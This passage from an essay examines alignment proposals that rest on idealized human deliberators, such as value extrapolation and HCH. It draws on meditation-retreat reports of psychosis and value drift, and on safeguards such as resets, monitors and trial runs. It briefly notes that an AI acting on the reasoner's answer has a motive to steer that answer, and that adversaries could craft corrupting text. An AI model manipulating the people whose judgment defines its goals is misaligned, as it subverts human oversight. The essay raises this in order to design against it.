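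The retreat evidence applies best when a person examines their own values alone for weeks or longer, with nobody to argue with and no easy way to stop. Even then, some harms probably carry over better than others. Fear, guilt, paranoia and unwarranted certainty can all arise from ordinary thinking about oneself. Losing the sense that one's thoughts are one's own seems more closely tied to watching them without acting on them, which deliberators don't need to do.

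Real questions often mix the two kinds of deliberation. Deciding whether to build a dam, for example, involves both the engineering question of whether it will hold and a judgment about whether the electricity is worth the loss of the fishery, which depends on what people value. A group of thinkers could work on the engineering question for a thousand years without resembling anyone at Samye Ling, but could begin to resemble the people there when they turned to the question of value.

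## Would an idealized reasoner face the same risk?

When Christiano introduced his 2012 proposal to the LessWrong forum in *formalizing value extrapolation*, one commenter expected the deliberating person to become mentally ill. The commenter imagined a kidnapper who puts someone in a box for the rest of their life to answer an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure a man called Brad of cancer. The prisoner might grow resentful, develop a mental illness "after the first 10 years", and give the wrong answer out of spite. Entertainment might distract the prisoner or change their values. If the simulation stopped as soon as they answered, they might think mostly about their own death.

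Christiano replied that the box was not quite the right picture, because a person with unlimited computing power would probably start by making an extremely pleasant place to work. They could then create a community of copies of themselves, emulations of other people (computer models of particular brains), or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth.

A pleasant environment is a reasonable safeguard against boredom and spite, but it does much less to protect someone who is delighted with a bad idea. The meditator whose job plan collapsed at the end of a retreat, for example, was neither bored nor spiteful.

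Other commenters doubted that the person would get as far as creating a community. One thought that designing a world from scratch might change someone's character as much as an untested psychedelic drug, and that a companion made to order could become a reason to put off the problem forever. Another pointed out that the first person would have to create the others and organize their society while keeping their own values steady, which is "far too hard for one person". The reasoner would therefore be alone while making the choices that shaped everything afterwards.

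Christiano did expect one change in values. The person would realize that their situation was hypothetical, and Christiano thought that in their place he would change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter. A retreatant who becomes convinced that the world around them is not real probably needs help, but this reasoner would be correct to believe it, so the belief would not be a warning sign.

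### Keeping the reasoner close to ordinary life

Christiano later helped define human values differently in a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal truthfully what it knows. When someone asked why the report did not reuse the 2012 definition, Christiano's main reason was that an AI might be unable to reason about anything so abstract. A lesser reason was that the 2012 plan relies on hypothetical people very unlike real ones, who "might reach bad conclusions or at least conclusions different from ours".

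The newer definition relies on people who live in the real world while an AI protects them. They describe the future they want for themselves, and they can defer questions they cannot yet answer to people in a possible future, who can defer them again. Ideally, these people would be indistinguishable from anyone else, so nobody could tell from their surroundings that they were one of the humans whose job was to work out the AI's goal.

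Using a society of people with jobs, neighbours and ordinary worries as the idealized reasoner would remove the problem of a reasoner who really does have a special mission. These people are also much less like retreatants, so most of the retreat evidence would not apply to them. Their values could still drift over the centuries, as any society's values do.

Christiano acknowledged that, even under the new definition, people might become wiser and realize that something had gone wrong in their past, but keep quiet because the AI might choose a future in which they did not exist if they spoke up. He thought this was basically a problem for any approach if their regret was about an early step in their own deliberation. The spiritual teacher who nearly walked off a balcony because of an "energy" is in a slightly similar position, since he would have a lot to lose by deciding that the experience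 was a symptom.

### Human values in unfamiliar conditions

In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, the alignment researcher Wei Dai compares human values to machine-learning systems, which often fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more dependable, and argues that even a well-intentioned AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development would not keep up. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a blunter version, which likens a human to "a really badly designed AI" that has passed certain tests on a very narrow range of inputs.

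Retreats test a version of this idea because they place people in conditions that few people have experienced before. Most retreatants seem to cope, which suggests that human values are not extremely brittle. Some who fail to cope don't notice it, as Dai's analogy would predict.

In another post, Dai suggested that an emulated person living in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment, with other people for company, could be safer than real humans, who may encounter strange situations and powerful manipulators. On this view, a reasoner's safety depends on how closely their life resembles one that people are known to handle well. The life of a person alone with an infinitely powerful computer would be very different from that from the start.

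Dai described moral reflection as one of humanity's built-in safety mechanisms. A commenter objected that reflection was the dangerous part and that gut feelings kept it in check, for instance when a grand theory of society recommends killing a whole class of people. Dai replied that instincts formed in a narrow range of situations are no guide to questions such as whether it is acceptable to shut down a computer game in which apparently sentient creatures have evolved. Dai later suggested that reasoning and instinct should check each other.

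Retreats can weaken that arrangement in two ways. The mother who felt nothing for her children could still think fairly well, but she had lost the feelings that might have helped her recognize a monstrous conclusion about family. Other retreatants feel intensely that they have discovered a truth, so their instincts support whatever they have just concluded. An idealized reasoner who reports being calm and free of attachments may have lost one of the two checks.

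In discussions of idealized reasoners, neither proponents nor critics cite evidence from meditation retreats. Both rely on thought experiments and comparisons with software.

### What if the reasoner stays sane?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined the view that a person should value whatever an idealized version of them would value. The view is appealing because it explains how people can be wrong about their own values. For example, a man who wants his puppy to be happy would stop wanting this if he learned that the puppy was a robot with no feelings. But idealization is supposed to do more than correct factual mistakes. Someone has to decide which changes count as improvements, and on this view there is no independent truth about value to check the result against.

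Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light for reasons no human can follow, and it says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. This being may be in perfect mental health, but the ordinary Carlsmith still cannot tell whether it has seen something precious or become an alien. A smaller example is a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Readers who finish it will think they have learned something, but an altruist who hasn't read it may call it brainwashing.

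Carlsmith tentatively concludes that people can choose how much authority to give their hypothetical selves, but that those selves cannot make the choice for them. If so, even preventing every breakdown would not prove that the reasoner's final values should bind anyone.

He also considers a test that suits retreats well. A conviction deserves less trust if the process that produced it could have convinced the person of anything. To check for this, designers could give several copies of a person different starting ideas, put them all through the same deliberation, and see whether each ended up convinced of the idea it started with. The Thai students who became more devout on a Buddhist retreat might have become more devout Christians on a Christian one.

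Carlsmith points out that the test has limits. People grow attached to whichever family or home town they happen to have, and this does not seem to make the attachment a mistake. Some misleading ideas would also pass the test, because they persuade people through their particular content.

### One very long deliberation

The person in the 2012 proposal could think for far longer than anyone has spent on retreat, so the total risk depends on how the danger changes over time. Suppose someone has a 0.1% chance of a serious breakdown in the first ten days. A figure like this is compatible with the evidence on short retreats, but all the numbers in this table are invented.

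| Risk in each ten-day block | Total after 1 year | After 10 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 3.6% | 31% | 97% |
| Falls: 0.1% divided by the number of the block | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Rises: 0.1% times the number of the block | about 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

With a constant risk of 0.1% per ten-day block, the chance of getting through a century, or about 3,650 blocks, is roughly 3%. With the falling risk, the hundredth block carries a hundredth of the first block's risk, as it might if people adapt. The rising risk represents damage that builds up.

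All three assumptions give the same risk for a single ten-day course, so a study of ten million people on such courses could measure the 0.1% very precisely without showing whether a century of thinking was fairly safe or almost certain to end in a breakdown.

The four-year retreat at Samye Ling gives a little evidence about which row is right. If the risk rose as fast as in the last row, more than nine in ten people would have broken down within two years. But 35 of the 46 retreatants finished, so a rise that steep is very unlikely for people like them. The other two rows are much harder to tell apart. Over four years, a constant risk would produce about six breakdowns among 46 people, while the falling risk would most likely produce none. Eleven people left for unknown reasons, so either row could be right.

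Even if researchers found that the risk falls during long retreats, this would not mean that anyone becomes safer with time. Suppose that one person in 100 has a 10% risk of breaking down in every block and the other 99 have no risk. The average risk starts at 0.1% and falls as the vulnerable people break down and leave, and the cumulative risk levels off at 1%. The risk in a plan that uses one person would depend on whether that person was among the 99.

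A breakdown also need not ruin the final answer. Many of the psychotic episodes in the case reports ended within days or weeks of treatment. With a constant risk of 0.1% per block and full recovery each time, someone would average between three and four episodes in a century. If each lasted a month, they would be ill for about 0.3% of the time, and could later discard what they had written while ill, if they recognized it. A slow change in values could be worse, because the person would seem healthy throughout and there would be no recovery to wait for.

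### A tree of short deliberations

Several of the retreatants in the case reports began to fall ill on the third day. If every copy in HCH works for only ten minutes, the copies avoid most harm that builds up in one mind through lost sleep, isolation or weeks of practice. But every copy still has the same weaknesses the person had at the start.

The number of copies also matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tree contains a million copies and each has a one in 10,000 chance of reaching a badly distorted conclusion. On average, about 100 copies would fail. Many of these failures might be harmless. If one copy decides that a dam's electricity would be free, the copy above it will probably notice the mistake. A failure is much more serious if it occurs near the top of the tree or produces a persuasive argument.

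Having five copies vote on each question would not correct mistakes in HCH, because the machine answers exactly as the person would, so copies that receive the same question will all give the same answer. If their failures were independent, the chance of three or more failing together would be about one in 100 billion. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on how institutions run by AI could keep the same goals for millions of years, suggests giving the voters slightly different backgrounds to counter drift that is effectively random. Such drift would not include an error that the person is inclined to make anyway.

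This makes the choice of person very important, as Hubinger recognizes. Hubinger also hopes that all the pressure toward particular answers will come from the humans in the tree and none from "memetic selection", in which ideas spread because people feel moved to share them, whether or not the ideas are true. Special knowledge was the most common kind of delusion-like idea in the Varieties interviews, and someone who believes they have urgent special knowledge has a reason to share it.

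One researcher has sketched an argument that a system of short-lived copies could still be safe. Suppose each copy of a person, Som, reads a page of text and works for an hour. The researcher assumes that almost no page Som would naturally come across can corrupt his values in that time. If a copy with sound values then writes only harmless pages, the next copy will also be safe, and so on through the whole system. Designers could then be confident about a very long deliberation after checking only one short step.

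A critic raised three problems:

- Anyone with a model of Som could search for a page that does corrupt him, even with fairly crude methods.
- The copies must pass information along if they are to match a person who thinks for days or years, so one copy could have a mistaken philosophical epiphany and pass that along too. Running the system many times with random variation would remove an epiphany that arose by chance, but not one to which Som was prone.
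- The system's answers are not pages that occur naturally, so the starting assumption does not cover any later question that draws on them.

The researcher found these objections reasonable and had no good response. The critic had no solution either and thought a rigorous argument would require a deep understanding of how to do philosophy correctly, which people may not achieve soon.

The retreat evidence moderately supports the assumption that an hour is safe. Most people can read about emptiness for an hour and then return to their normal activities. But short sessions are not safe for everyone. The young man who meditated to YouTube videos suffered adverse effects from them.

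The step from one copy to the next looks weaker. A monk at a Zen centre heard a student roaring and laughing hysterically and sent him home, but a copy who receives a page of neat prose cannot see whether its author had slept or was trembling. The job plan might have looked excellent on paper, and a reader with ten minutes would have had little chance of discovering that it could not work. Short-lived copies are less likely than a retreatant to become deluded, but they are also poorly placed to notice when someone else is.

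### Sleep, breaks and company

The easiest safeguard is to let the reasoner sleep. Short nights made volunteers more paranoid but not more grandiose, so a well-rested reasoner should be less fearful but could still develop an inflated sense of mission. The reasoner may also be unable to sleep when given the chance, as many retreatants have been. If the reasoner starts sleeping three hours a night and says they have never felt better, the deliberation should stop.

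The evidence that breaks would help is mixed. Most practitioners in the Varieties study said their difficulties eased when they practised less, and the job plan did not outlast the retreat. Designers could therefore count only the conclusions that the reasoner still held after a month of gardening and seeing friends. This would filter out ideas that depend on an unusual state of mind, but it would miss many others, since most of the people with delusion-like ideas still had them outside formal practice.

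Christiano's answer to the kidnapping story relies heavily on having other people around, and retreats show that this alone is not enough. Most of the practitioners in the Varieties study had a teacher when their difficulties began. The man who believed in the "set-up" had teachers and fellow students around him, but the people who insisted that he get help were his parents, who did not share the retreat's beliefs.

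Copies of the reasoner would be a poor substitute for parents like these. They would start with the same blind spots, and a reasoner who could create companions could presumably remove the ones who disagreed. Other people would be better but may be hard to get. One LessWrong commenter thought no moral person would recreate humanity by simulating enormous numbers of possible worlds, because some of those worlds would be hellish. The simplest solution is for the designers to include several very different people from the beginning and give none of them the power to dismiss the rest.

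### Screening and trial runs

Screening for mental illness would probably lower the risk, but most of the practitioners with delusion-like ideas would have passed it. A trial run would test people directly. If vulnerable people have a 10% risk in each ten-day block, as in the earlier example, a ten-month trial (30 blocks) would identify about 96% of them. But a trial is informative only if it resembles the real deliberation. The man who believed in the "set-up" would have passed three trials before the retreat on which he fell ill. Designers would have to test people under the pressure they will face, which might include knowing that an AI will act on their answer.

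Emulations would make much better tests possible. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how an organization could put copies of an emulated person through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while observing their software directly. Someone who ran 10,000 copies through a simulated decade could learn which row of the table was closest to the truth for that person, something retreat researchers will never be able to do. The copies might suffer, though, and some would presumably go mad. This approach also requires running the person's mind, whereas in the 2012 proposal the AI only has to reason about what the person would conclude.

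### Resets

A reset replaces a person who has been working for a while with an earlier saved copy. Shulman suggests doing this after short periods of work to prevent "ideological drift". *AGI and Lock-in* proposes that an institution facing an important or unfamiliar decision consult a completely reset mind that knows only what it needs to judge the matter.

No retreat has a comparable reset, since people keep their memories when they go home. The case reports are encouraging because most of the episodes took days to develop, and a reset every evening would come before them. A reset would not help someone who reacts within a single session, like the young man with the videos.

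A reset's main drawback is that it removes learning along with damage. For longer tasks, Shulman suggests saving a new state after the person has learned what they need, but that state also preserves whatever else the learning did to them. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions an extreme option in which an institution prevents all reasoning that could plausibly change its values, and so stops philosophy. Preventing that reasoning would defeat the purpose of asking someone to deliberate about values.

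Resets may be more useful as a comparison. A fresh copy could hear the long deliberator's conclusion and the best arguments for it, then say whether it was convinced. *AGI and Lock-in* treats strong disagreement from less-informed versions as a sign that something may have gone wrong. The man with the "set-up" theory would surely have rejected it on the first day of his fourth retreat. But Lawson's younger self might have rejected his later belief in something divine, and that belief need not have been a symptom. Disagreement is a good reason to pause and look for the cause, but it does not show which version is right.

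### Outside monitors and the freedom to stop

Affected people often cannot recognize their own error, so somebody else usually has to. In the retreat cases, relatives, doctors and at least one monk did so. Some people, including the woman on the emptiness retreat, have doubts early on but soon lose them. A monitor should therefore question the person often from the first day, and act on the first worrying answer without waiting for them to agree.

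Monitors can fail too. That woman's teacher did, and so did the staff who let the man with the "set-up" theory decide for himself whether to go to hospital. So monitors need the authority to stop the deliberation, and they should not be committed to its success. Even then, they will be much better at spotting a person who has stopped sleeping than at spotting a healthy person with mistaken values. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly concedes that supervisors who know less than the system they supervise may prevent catastrophic actions but cannot judge every decision.

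In the 2012 proposal, monitoring also conflicts with security. An AI that acts on the reasoner's conclusion has a motive to influence that conclusion, for example by getting the reasoner to set an easy goal. A LessWrong commenter therefore argued that the simulated world should take no input from outside and send out its result blindly. This would keep out human monitors as well as the AI, so the monitors would have to be simulated people inside the same world, who might drift along with the reasoner.

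Being free to stop is valuable, but the people who most need to stop are often the least likely to, like the woman who resumed meditating three weeks after her first psychotic episode.

Stopping also carries a risk for an idealized reasoner that it doesn't for a retreatant, because an AI may act on the answer the reasoner gives when they stop. If one person can end the deliberation alone, they can do so just after becoming certain that they have been chosen to save humanity. The designers should let the reasoner rest or quit at any time, but should not let them submit a final answer alone. They could require approval from a group of dissimilar people, including some who took no part in the deliberation, and ask the reasoner to confirm the answer after a long break. As the commenter with the kidnapping story feared, someone who expects the simulation to end with their answer has a strong reason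 never to give one, so the plan should also let them go on living afterwards.
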